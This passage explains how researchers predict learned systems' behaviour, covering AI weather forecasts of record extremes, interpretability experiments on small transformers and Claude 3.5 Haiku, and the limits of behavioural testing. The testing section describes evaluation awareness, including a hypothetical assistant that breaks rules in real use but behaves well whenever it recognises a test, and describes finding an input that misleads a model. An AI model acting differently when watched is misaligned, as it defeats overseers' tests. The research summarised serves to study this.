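Even a perfect forecast of the average outcome looks too low on record days, and looks worse the further the weather goes beyond the record. Scoring only the extreme days therefore rewards people who exaggerate, a problem statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. It applies to networks such as GraphCast because developers train them to minimise squared error, and the average of the possible outcomes is the forecast that minimises it. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove the general result and conclude that growing underestimation is not by itself evidence that a network's forecasts are capped.

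That is correct, but the argument does not explain why HRES did better on the same days. HRES produces one possible future, not an average. If it picked one of the five temperatures at random, its forecasts on record days would also average 40, but its typical error would be about 4.2 degrees, compared with 3.2 for always forecasting 40. To do better than a forecast of the average on record days, HRES must have some information about which outcome is coming, forecast extremes too often, or benefit from the data used to score it.

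Wessel and colleagues found that on record days in 2022, HRES was warmer than the average of its centre's ensemble more than 80 per cent of the time. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. The researchers attribute the difference to HRES being a single run, which doesn't shrink towards the average. That cannot be the full reason, because a randomly chosen ensemble member is also a single run and would be warmer than the average only about half the time.

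Part of the answer is that the physics-based model, HRES, forecasts extremes more often. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three networks on 2022 data. Zhongwei Zhang was also first author of the original study. The networks' errors on extremes were mostly misses, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms. Scores based only on observed extremes, which ignore false alarms, tended to favour HRES. Scores that also covered other days generally favoured the networks.

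The second kind of score also weights some errors more than others. One such score, a version of squared error that counts only the part of an error beyond the record, penalises a false alarm three times as much as an equally large miss. That may suit a user for whom false alarms are expensive, but someone deciding whether to evacuate a hospital would probably want misses penalised more.

Zhang and colleagues checked for the forecaster's dilemma by choosing days when both HRES and the fine-tuned GraphCast forecast a record. HRES still did better. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check and found that the result depended on which data they used as the truth.

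The cyclone experiment is less open to this objection. Sun and colleagues also chose storms that turned out to be extreme, but they tested networks of the same design on the same storms. Choosing extreme storms would make every network's forecasts look too weak, so it cannot explain why only the networks trained without strong cyclones failed so badly.

### Correcting the forecasts before comparing them

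A forecast that is always too mild can still be useful if its error is predictable. If temperatures of about 41°C have usually followed a forecast of 38°C, a forecaster can correct for the difference. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, applied one such correction to HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. At each of 29,040 points, they used 702 forecasts from 2020 and the weather that followed to convert each single-number forecast into a set of probabilities. They required only that a higher forecast never reduce the probability of exceeding any given value. After this correction, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most information about extremes in most settings, and the ranking changed little when the threshold was a historical record.

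This shows that the networks' forecasts contained useful signs of the coming records, but not that anyone could have made the correction in time, because the researchers fitted it to the same outcomes they used to score it. The corrected probabilities cover only temperatures that occur in the fitting data, so a correction fitted to earlier years could not have given any probability to a temperature above the old record. The forecaster would still face the original problem of having to assume how the relationship continues beyond that record.

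### Two versions of the truth

Researchers must also choose a dataset to represent the actual weather. One option is ERA5, which comes from an older version of the European centre's model, with points about 31 kilometres apart. The other is the HRES analysis, the state from which each HRES forecast starts. It comes from a newer version with points about 9 kilometres apart, so it shows mountains and coasts in more detail. Wessel and colleagues compared the two for 2022, using records from the same years. ERA5 had 622,799 cases of record heat and the HRES analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 cases were in both.

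A network trained on ERA5 tends to reproduce the peculiarities of ERA5, and HRES tends to reproduce those of its own analysis. Suppose one afternoon is 40 degrees in ERA5 and 38.5 in the HRES analysis. If the network forecasts 39.6 and HRES forecasts 38.7, the network has the smaller error against ERA5 but the larger error against the HRES analysis.

Van Velthoven and colleagues found this with real forecasts. They chose the heat records of 2020 according to ERA5, then measured the typical error of the two-day forecasts, in degrees, against each version of the truth:

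| | Error against ERA5 | Error against the HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the common practice of scoring each model against its own reference data. They also scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analysis alone. HRES performed best, but the table suggests that scoring against ERA5 might have reversed the result for heat. Zhang and colleagues' result for wind is more secure, because HRES had the smallest typical error on the wind records that occurred, whichever data Van Velthoven and colleagues used.

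Weather station measurements provide a partly independent check on the forecasts, although both reconstructions already use them. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts with measurements from 5,778 stations and found that newer learned systems predicted record heat better than the physics-based ensemble.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

Those newer systems produce many possible futures instead of one average, so researchers can compare them directly with a physics-based ensemble. If 10 of the 50 forecasts in an ensemble exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 20 per cent. Two studies from October 2026 compared the two kinds of ensemble for land areas in 2022.

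Wessel and colleagues tested two Google DeepMind systems, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, on heat, using the HRES analysis as the truth. Three days ahead, the systems' errors in the forecast probability of a record were 24 and 21 per cent lower than those of the European centre's physics-based ensemble. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the learned systems. A standard statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, cut the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9 and 16 per cent. Most of the physics-based ensemble's misses therefore came from a fault that weather services already know how to correct, though the learned systems still gave better probabilities overall.

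Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned systems on heat, cold and wind, using ERA5 as the main reference for what happened. Their score compares the probabilities a system gives to values beyond a record with what happened, and it includes days without records. Two days ahead, the learned systems reduced the error by 18 to 34 per cent for heat and 34 to 41 per cent for cold. Ten days ahead, the reductions were 2 to 10 per cent for heat and 9 to 17 per cent for cold.

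They then raised the threshold to two standard deviations beyond the old record, based on how much the monthly extreme varies from year to year. The advantage for heat two days ahead grew to between 55 and 62 per cent. For wind, WeatherNext 2 did 16 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record two days ahead, but 5 per cent worse at the higher threshold ten days ahead. U-Cast showed the same decline. ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead of the physics-based ensemble throughout, while the fourth system, a small version of GenCast, was worse than the ensemble at every threshold.

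The growing advantage for heat is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 28 cases passed the higher threshold, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often, so the learned systems' advantage came mostly from raising fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18 per cent larger than the physics-based ensemble's. Van Velthoven and colleagues suggest that part of the advantage may come from defining the records with ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of the physics-based ensemble.

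The cold results are better evidence of skill at forecasting the extremes themselves. At the higher threshold, WeatherNext 2's error on the 203 cases that occurred was about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

Both studies cover a single year, but they are enough to reject the general claim that learned forecasts fail once the weather passes a local record. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic systems too. After the original study, co-author Sebastian Engelke had said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. The October studies make that hard to maintain as a claim about forecast accuracy for record heat, but they do not test it for the strongest cyclones.

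### Whether a local record is a new condition

In the strict sense used here, every day's weather is a new condition. Zhang and colleagues cite the mathematical point that in a system with very many variables, almost every new state lies outside the region that past states enclose, even if each variable is within its usual range. They therefore used a simpler test and counted a state as outside the training data if at least one variable was beyond its past range for that place and month.

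By this test, 27 degrees in April can be a record at a place that reaches 27 degrees every July. The training data then include that temperature at the same place in another month, and probably in April somewhere further south. A network that uses the same numbers $\theta$ for the entire globe can apply what it learned from those cases. Zhang and colleagues mention the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which was unprecedented there but which GraphCast predicted well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other regions.

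The cyclone experiment suggests that a better criterion is whether the same physical process has occurred at a similar strength anywhere in the data. Strong Atlantic cyclones met this criterion for Pacific cyclones, but deep storms outside the tropics did not meet it for tropical cyclones, despite their low pressure. Applying it requires some knowledge of what drives each kind of storm, since pressure alone does not show which storms are alike. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that the atmosphere can also be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record.

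Whether a record is new only to its region or new to the whole world matters more as the climate warms. Many new heat records will probably resemble past weather in hotter places, so learned models may forecast them well. Sun and colleagues cite a study by Rackow and colleagues, who found that such models keep fairly robust short-term skill under climate change. But there are no such precedents for new heat records in the hottest places, or for a cyclone stronger than any on record. In these cases, physics-based models have an advantage in principle, because the equations of motion will be the same in a warmer climate, although their approximate rules for clouds may need adjusting.

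The same limit applies to networks that simulate climate. Because these networks are fast, researchers hope to run them for thousands of simulated years and count how often rare disasters occur. Sun and colleagues warn that if a network cannot produce storms stronger than those in its few decades of training data, a longer run will not give reliable statistics about such storms.

One remedy is to generate the missing extremes with a physics-based model and add them to the training data. Sun and colleagues consider this more promising than generating them with another network, and Smart Cities Dive's *Can AI accurately predict weather?* (2026) reports that they are working on a feedback loop between the two kinds of model. The network would then train on storms that were simulated from physical equations but never observed. Its forecasts of those storms could be no more trustworthy than the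 physics-based simulation until they could be tested against a real one.

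## Predicting a neural network's behaviour from its internals

Researchers can read every number inside a neural network, change some of them and run the network again, whereas meteorologists can only observe the atmosphere. Researchers can therefore test directly whether knowing how a network works helps predict its responses to new conditions. The network does not change after training, so a new condition is simply a new input.

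Interpretability research studies what networks have learned and why they respond as they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people choose how a network learns but not what it learns. Developers can find a network's response to a particular input by running it, without an explanation, but people can send a language model far more inputs than its developers could ever try. With a good explanation, developers could work out which kinds of input lead to wrong or dangerous responses before a user sends one.

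### Attention heads and ablation

A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are its *activations*.

Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which carry information from one token to another. For the token at position $i$, a head computes

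$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is information taken from the token at position $j$, and the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1. The weights are the head's *attention*. If nearly all the weight is on one earlier token, the head in effect copies information from that token.

*Ablation* means disabling part of a network to see what changes. A researcher can, for example, make all of a head's attention weights equal, so that it still passes on information but no longer selects it. If the network then fails at a task, the selection probably mattered. If nothing changes, the head may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may have compensated for it.

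Researchers use such evidence to propose a mechanism, an account of what the network's parts compute and how the network combines the results. The proposed mechanism is an explanatory model of the network, which is itself a learned predictor.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about mechanisms should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a program that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine article. In its training data, the doctors and the men are the same people. A researcher finds a neuron (a single unit of the network) that is active whenever the text mentions one of them. The neuron could be detecting doctors, in which case the program infers a person's sex from their job, or it could be detecting men. Both explanations fit the training data, and only a different kind of input, such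 as a sentence about a male nurse, can show which is right.

Researchers usually test a proposed mechanism by changing the network's internals and checking whether the output changes as expected. They rarely test whether the mechanism predicts the network's output on inputs they didn't use to find it.

### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did run such a test. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of up to 40 brackets were correct. The training data fitted two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is correct if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. These two strings show the difference:

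| String | Opening minus closing brackets so far | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | correct | correct |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | correct | incorrect |

Li and colleagues left out of the training data every string that, like `())(`, has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested. Half of the training strings were properly nested and the other half had unequal numbers of brackets, so the nesting rule and the counting rule agreed on all of them. Among strings with ten brackets of each kind, ten in 11 are of the omitted type.

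All the networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on new strings like those used in training, so a held-out test could not show which rule they followed. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 of the omitted strings. Sixty-six networks accepted every one, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90 per cent, close to what the nesting rule requires, but only three of these rejected them all. Many of the rest were somewhere in between. Networks with the same design sometimes behaved very differently because they had started from different random numbers or received the training strings in a different order.

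### Forecasting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues wanted to forecast, without using any of the omitted strings, which rule a network would follow. They examined each head's attention at the end of the string, where the network classifies it. A bracket is a *violation* if the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones at that point. In `())(((`, which both rules reject, only the third bracket is a violation. A head tracks violations if it gives every violation more attention than any other bracket, or if it gives every violation less. Li and colleagues looked for heads that did this on at least 80 per cent of the relevant training-type strings.

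A network that only counts brackets does not need this information, so one with a tracking head has probably learned nesting. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, the head was a good predictor of behaviour: 96 per cent of those with a tracking head rejected most of the omitted strings. But 32 per cent of the networks that rejected most of them had no tracking head.

Li and colleagues also compared three ways to predict the rule for networks they had set aside. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The settings are the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of a penalty on large weights during training.

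| Basis of the forecast | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| The settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For familiar settings, looking up how similar networks had turned out predicted behaviour better than examining the internals. For a new combination of layers and penalty, the lookup was hardly better than guessing, but the internals were still informative. The scores for familiar settings also include one-layer networks, which were easy to predict because they never learned nesting and never had a tracking head.

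The simple statistics, which the researchers had chosen without reference to the nesting rule, predicted behaviour slightly better than the tracking heads did. They included the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. Breiman's random forest method combined them into a forecast, which therefore needed information from inside the network but no theory of brackets. Training the forest required many networks whose behaviour was already known, whereas the researchers found the tracking heads by thinking about the task.

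### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Most tracking heads were switching heads, which gave violations more weight if the string ended in a violation and less weight if it did not. A smaller number always gave violations more weight.

To find out what the attention heads contributed, Li and colleagues made every head in a network weight all positions equally. Accuracy on training-type strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average. On the omitted strings, networks whose heads always favoured violations became less likely to follow the nesting rule, so their attention had supported it. Networks with switching heads became more likely to follow the rule, so their attention had been suppressing it, even though switching heads were a sign that a network had learned nesting. Ablating one head at a time produced the same effects, but weaker.

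The appendix makes this less surprising. In the ablation test, Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on the omitted strings, where a quarter of the switching heads changed to always favouring violations. A forecaster would have only the training-type strings, and when the researchers sorted the heads by their behaviour on those, ablation tended to weaken nesting for both types. So most of the signs available to a forecaster probably did come from networks whose attention supported the rule, and she could not have identified the suppressing heads without running the new strings.

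The ablations also affected familiar and new strings differently, with a correlation of only 0.24 between the two effects across the networks. Li and colleagues suggest that a network may have backup parts that make up for the loss on familiar strings but not on new ones. If so, an ablation that changes nothing on familiar data is weak evidence that a part is unimportant.

A second experiment used 79 networks trained to turn English statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the main auxiliary verb to the front gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main one, so both rules fitted. Attention heads that focused on the main auxiliary predicted, with a score of 0.76, which networks would form questions correctly when the two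 rules gave different results. But ablating those heads changed the networks' accuracy on these questions by less than one percentage point on average.

### Checking whether a mechanism is still working

Li and colleagues compared many networks, but an engineer usually has only one and wants to know which of its answers are wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion adjustable numbers. They got better results from causal tests.

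One of their tasks is to determine whether an item costs between, say, 5 and 10 dollars. In the proposed mechanism, the model checks the price against each limit and answers "yes" if the price passes both checks. To find where the model stores the result of a check, the researchers copy part of its activations from one question to another. Suppose the item costs 7 dollars in one question and 3 in the other. If the copied part stores the result of the check against the lower limit, copying it from the 3-dollar question into the 7-dollar one should change the answer from "yes" to "no".

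They use the same operation to judge answers to unfamiliar questions. For example, after the model answers a question about prices in lira, they copy the stored result into several familiar questions about dollars. If the model then gives the answers that the mechanism predicts, it probably handled the lira question in its usual way, and its answer to that question is probably right.

They compared this copying test with two simpler methods. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability that it assigns to its own answer. The other is a *probe*, here a small classifier trained to recognise right and wrong answers from the activations at the last token of the question. The scores are the probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one:

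| Questions | Confidence | Probe | Copying test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, familiar | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Prices, in lira | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, familiar | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Names, from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Exam questions, familiar | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Exam questions, with a distraction | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

In the names task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to". The copying test gave the best results in eight of the ten tests with changed questions.

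The probe did best on familiar price questions, so an engineer who relied on a held-out test would have chosen it. On questions in lira, it was not much better than guessing. Even a probe trained on the activations that the mechanism uses fell from 0.96 to 0.69. Checking whether those activations still had their usual effect helped most.

Some activations in the early layers strongly affected the answer but did not reliably predict whether it was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these easily whether or not it later makes a mistake. For example, a model might read both price limits correctly but then make an error when comparing them with the price.

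The copying test only works once the model has processed the new question, so an engineer can use it to flag a doubtful answer but not to identify beforehand which questions will cause trouble. It also requires a proposed mechanism. For the exam questions, which range from algebra to international law, the researchers knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format, and the copying test had little or no advantage over confidence on these questions.

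### An input designed to mislead

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used their understanding of a mechanism inside a model to find an input that would mislead it. They studied how the company's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with lines of fixed width, as in many old emails. The model has to predict a line break whenever the next word will not fit. It receives only tokens, without their lengths in characters, so it cannot see the edge of the page as a person can.

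The proposed mechanism has these steps:

1. Several heads add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.
2. The model measures the width of earlier lines in a similar way.
3. Other heads compare the two numbers to estimate how much space is left.
4. The model compares this space with the length of the word it is about to predict.

The third step needs several heads because a single head would respond in much the same way to 5 and 17 remaining characters. After finding the first one, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others.

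In their main example, the current line has 42 characters and the limit is 50, so "aluminum" and its full stop do not fit. When they replaced the internal character count with the count for a different position, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. When they removed the count, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.

These tests altered the model's internals. Gurnee and colleagues also tried to mislead the model by changing only its input text. The heads that measure a line normally find its start by putting weight on the previous line break. The researchers searched other kinds of text for exceptions and found that, in lists of changes to computer code, some of these heads instead put weight on `@@`, a marker after which it can make sense to restart the count. They therefore expected `@@` to disrupt the count in ordinary prose too.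 When they inserted it into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, it disrupted the prediction of a line break.

They also inserted 180 different pairs of characters. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a line break, but a line break usually remained the model's top prediction. A few pairs, most of them associated with code, disrupted the prediction badly, and many of these also drew the heads' attention away from the line break.

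This prediction about inputs succeeded, but it did not come from the mechanism alone. The researchers found `@@` by watching the same heads on a wider range of text. A tester with no knowledge of the mechanism could also have found it, because the roughly 95 characters on a keyboard make about 9,000 pairs, and a computer can try them all. There are about $6 \times 10^{19}$ sequences of ten characters, so a tester would need some idea of where to look.

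### Whether a reliable sign is an explanation

Li and colleagues defend using signs that are not causes by pointing to other sciences. Studies have found, for example, that people with red hair respond differently to painkillers. A doctor can use hair colour to help predict a patient's response, although dyeing the patient's hair would not change that response. Philosophers disagree about whether a theory needs to do more than provide such predictions.

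*Realists* hold that the things in a successful theory, such as quarks, exist and act on the world. A realist would want to know which parts of the network produce its verdict, and would not accept that a head that suppresses nesting helps explain why the network follows the nesting rule. *Instrumentalists* hold that a theory only has to predict what people will observe. Li and colleagues take this view of their own work, and consider it enough that the nesting rule predicts the network's verdicts and that a researcher can infer the rule from traces in the network's attention.

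The tracking heads are only evidence for an explanation. The nesting rule comes closer to being an explanation, since it classifies any string. But it does not describe how the network classifies strings, so it does not help to predict the network's mistakes. Of the 28 networks that mostly followed the rule, 25 still accepted some of the omitted strings, and the rule does not indicate which ones.

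The instrumentalist answer is good enough for forecasting a new network's behaviour as long as that network resembles the ones behind the correlation. Prediction can weaken when it does not, as the fall from 0.85 to 0.73 under new training settings shows. The answer is not good enough for repairing a network, because an engineer who strengthened the switching heads to make the network follow the nesting rule more strictly could have the opposite effect.

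Realists, for their part, have difficulty knowing when they have found the true mechanism. Lee and colleagues point out that several features can each appear to control the same behaviour, with no agreed way to choose between them. Ablation does not identify the right one either if its results depend on the data. Both sides can agree to test a proposed mechanism on new inputs, because realists should also expect a true mechanism to predict well.

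### What the researchers knew beforehand

In the bracket experiment, the researchers knew the two candidate rules because they had built the data around them, but 18 networks followed a third rule that they had not expected. On the omitted strings, these networks accepted anything that began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using this rule on training-type strings, where it would have misjudged half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from an early stage of training. They discovered it by looking at the networks' outputs on the omitted strings, and a forecaster would not have those outputs.

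Gurnee and colleagues started with less knowledge and at first made little progress. They searched the activations for quantities they thought the model might use, but had not realised that the model represents line width separately from the current position. They succeeded only after using a method that breaks activations into simpler components without requiring researchers to specify what to look for. They then needed specially constructed texts to work out what the components represented.

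A mechanism can also change its role when the data change. In the bracket networks, 23 per cent of the heads that tracked violations on familiar strings no longer did so on the new ones. Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem in a language model. Researchers had applied one of these decomposition methods to activations from chat conversations and found a component linked to refusing harmful requests, but it did not carry over when the model processed ordinary web text.

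The bracket networks had at most about 153,000 adjustable numbers, far fewer than any useful language model. A contest that began in 2026, described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), tests whether internals can support forecasts for much larger networks. After a model has solved a difficult mathematics problem, such as finding a length in a triangle with given sides, entrants must use its internals to judge whether it would still succeed on most variants of the problem, such as those with different sides.

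The organisers supplied two simple methods for entrants to improve on, and tested both on a model with eight billion parameters. Guessing would be right half the time. A probe of the model's activations was right 58 per cent of the time, with a reported spread of 7.5 points, so it may have been little better than guessing. A method based on the model's confidence while it wrote out its reasoning was right 69 per cent of the time.

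Some of the apparent advantage of looking inside a model can come from reading its output badly. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small language model that answered "yes" to every question in a test and so was right exactly half the time. A probe could recover much better answers from its activations, but so could someone who looked only at the scores the model gave its possible answers, because the threshold between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place. A single correction to that threshold raised the accuracy to 81 per cent. This does not undermine the comparison by Huang and colleagues, because their measure depends on how a method ranks answers, not on the threshold. Still, a forecast from internals should have to beat the best forecast from outputs alone, including methods like those in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which use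 some of a model's responses to predict others.

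## Predicting an AI system's behaviour from tests

A company that buys an AI system usually cannot examine its internals, and even the company that built it can explain only a little of what it finds there. Both rely mainly on tests, in which they give the system many inputs and count how often it fails.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a bank wants to know how often a new assistant will reveal one customer's details to another. It runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no leak. If each conversation has the same chance $p$ of a leak, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean conversations in a row is $(1-p)^n$. With 95 per cent confidence, the bank can reject any $p$ that would make such a record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value it cannot reject is given by

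$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 conversations, this limit is 0.1 per cent. If the assistant handles a million conversations a day, the test does not rule out 1,000 leaks a day. To be confident of no more than one leak a day, the bank would need three million test conversations without a leak.

The trials also have to be independent. If the bank's staff wrote 30 scenarios and ran each one 100 times, the resulting 3,000 conversations provide little more evidence about other scenarios than 30 trials would, so the limit is about 10 per cent.

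The bound applies only to conversations sampled in the same way as the test conversations. Suppose 1 per cent of real customers write in a mixture of two languages, but the test included no such conversations. The test results would not rule out a leak in every one of them, so the overall rate could be as high as 1.1 per cent, eleven times the calculated limit. Some customers will also try to cause a leak, and a random sample of ordinary conversations is poor evidence about them.

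### When the system can recognise a test

The conditions in which an AI system is tested may include signs that it is being tested. If the system behaves differently when those signs are present, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the difference, just as years of fuel records taken with the furnace on could not show what happens when it is off.

Suppose an assistant breaks a rule in 5 per cent of real conversations. It recognises nine out of ten tests and never breaks the rule in those. The testers will measure a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. If it recognised every test, they would measure zero however many tests they ran.

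Researchers call the ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured it by asking language models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. The score was the probability of ranking a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real case. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both recognised tests more accurately when the transcript showed an agent (a system that carries out tasks using tools) than an ordinary chat.

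This experiment shows that a model can recognise many tests when asked to, but not that models do so unprompted or then behave differently. Still, testers can no longer assume that a test and real use are the same condition. They can reduce the difference by replaying real conversations, but only for situations that have already occurred. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests, including deliberate attacks to find a system's faults, are not robust against a system that behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. They hope that evidence from the system's internals can help.

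### One record, two opposite choices

Even if a system doesn't act differently when it is being tested, it can be impossible to predict its decisions in a new environment from its behaviour in tests. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how far a system's behaviour in one environment determines its decisions in another.

The predictions rest on two assumptions about the system. The first is that it acts as if it had a structural causal model of its surroundings, called its *world model*, and takes whichever decision has the best expected result according to that model. The second is that it is *grounded*, meaning that its world model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observers also know these effects and what the system is trying to maximise, but they can't see its world model.

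In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B, to maximise the number of patients who recover. Blood pressure, which has two levels, 0 and 1, also affects recovery. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can observe. The company then wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at level 1. The table gives two world models the system might have. "Yes" means the patient recovers.

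| Type | Usual blood pressure | Training, A | Training, B | Fixed at 1, first model, A | Fixed at 1, first model, B | Fixed at 1, second model, A | Fixed at 1, second model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
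| Recover | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Both world models fit everything in the training environment, so a system with either one would choose B there. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure, a system with the first model would still choose B, while a system with the second model would switch to A. The observers cannot tell from the training record which system they have.

The two models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5. Patients of types 1 and 4 already have blood pressure at level 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them, and both models must match the record. They make up 40 per cent of patients. B cures both types and A cures only type 4, which gives B an advantage of 20 percentage points across all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent respond at level 1. In the worst case for B, A cures all of them and B cures none, so B's total advantage is $0.2 - 0.6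 = -0.4$. In the worst case for A, B cures all of them and A cures none, so A's total advantage is $-0.2 - 0.6 = -0.8$.

Bellot and colleagues report these bounds. The observers could rule out one treatment only if the other's lowest possible advantage over it were above zero. Both lowest advantages are negative, so the observers can rule out neither treatment. The record still tightens the bounds, which would both be −1 without it.

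### When behaviour does narrow the prediction

The same reasoning shows when the observers can predict the choice. They can rule out A exactly when

$$P_B(\text{level 1, recovers}) - P_A(\text{level 1, recovers}) > 1 - P(\text{level 1})$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are probabilities in the training environment under each treatment. The left side is B's known advantage, and the right side is the share of patients whose response at level 1 is unknown. Suppose 90 per cent of the training patients had blood pressure at level 1, and B cured 20 percentage points more of them than A did. The known advantage is then 0.18 and the unknown share is 0.1, so the system must choose B. Observers can therefore predict the system's choice if the new condition was already common in training and one decision was clearly better there.

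Observing the system in several environments also helps. If a change will fix both blood pressure and weight at set values, a record from a hospital where doctors had already fixed one of them can tighten the bounds, provided that the system is grounded there too. Knowledge about the causes also helps, such as knowing that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once observers account for a third variable.

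If the system learns only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. Partial information about the change can still be too little. In one of the paper's examples, the system moves to an older population in which, for unknown reasons, 90 per cent of patients have blood pressure at level 1, up from 40 per cent in training. The bounds for patients at that level are −0.55 and −1, which are wider than when a drug fixed blood pressure at a known level.

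Weaker assumptions also widen the bounds. If the system's world model can be slightly wrong about the training environment, with probabilities off by up to 0.1 in total, the bounds become about −0.55 and −0.88. If the system maximises its own measure of health, which agrees with the official one for at least 90 per cent of the patients who officially recover, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82.

Bellot and colleagues also consider fairness. On one definition, a decision is fair to a patient if the expected result would have been the same had the patient belonged to another group, such as the other sex. They prove that a system's behaviour can never show whether a decision is fair in this sense according to the system's own world model, because the observed behaviour is always consistent with both a world model in which the decision is perfectly fair and one in which it is very unfair.

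These bounds describe what is possible without measuring how likely it is. Training may rarely produce a world model in which treatment B stops working for type 2 patients once their blood pressure changes. Observers who knew this about the system's inductive bias could make a better forecast, but they could not learn it from the record. In this example, the company could also simply give the system some cases of patients on the second drug and see which treatment it recommends. The bounds matter most for changes that nobody thought to test.

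### Predicting scores from abilities and demands

A developer who cannot test an AI system under every condition needs a way to predict its performance on one task from its results on others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, did this by describing what each task requires. They took this approach because a model's average score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions, is a poor guide to how it will do on any single question. A model that scores 79.8 per cent on a mathematics benchmark may be almost certain to answer one question correctly and have almost no chance on another.

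They defined 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", and each step up is meant to cut the number of people who could answer the question to about a tenth. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all the scales, following written instructions with examples. Its ratings agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 900, although the human raters had all co-written the paper.

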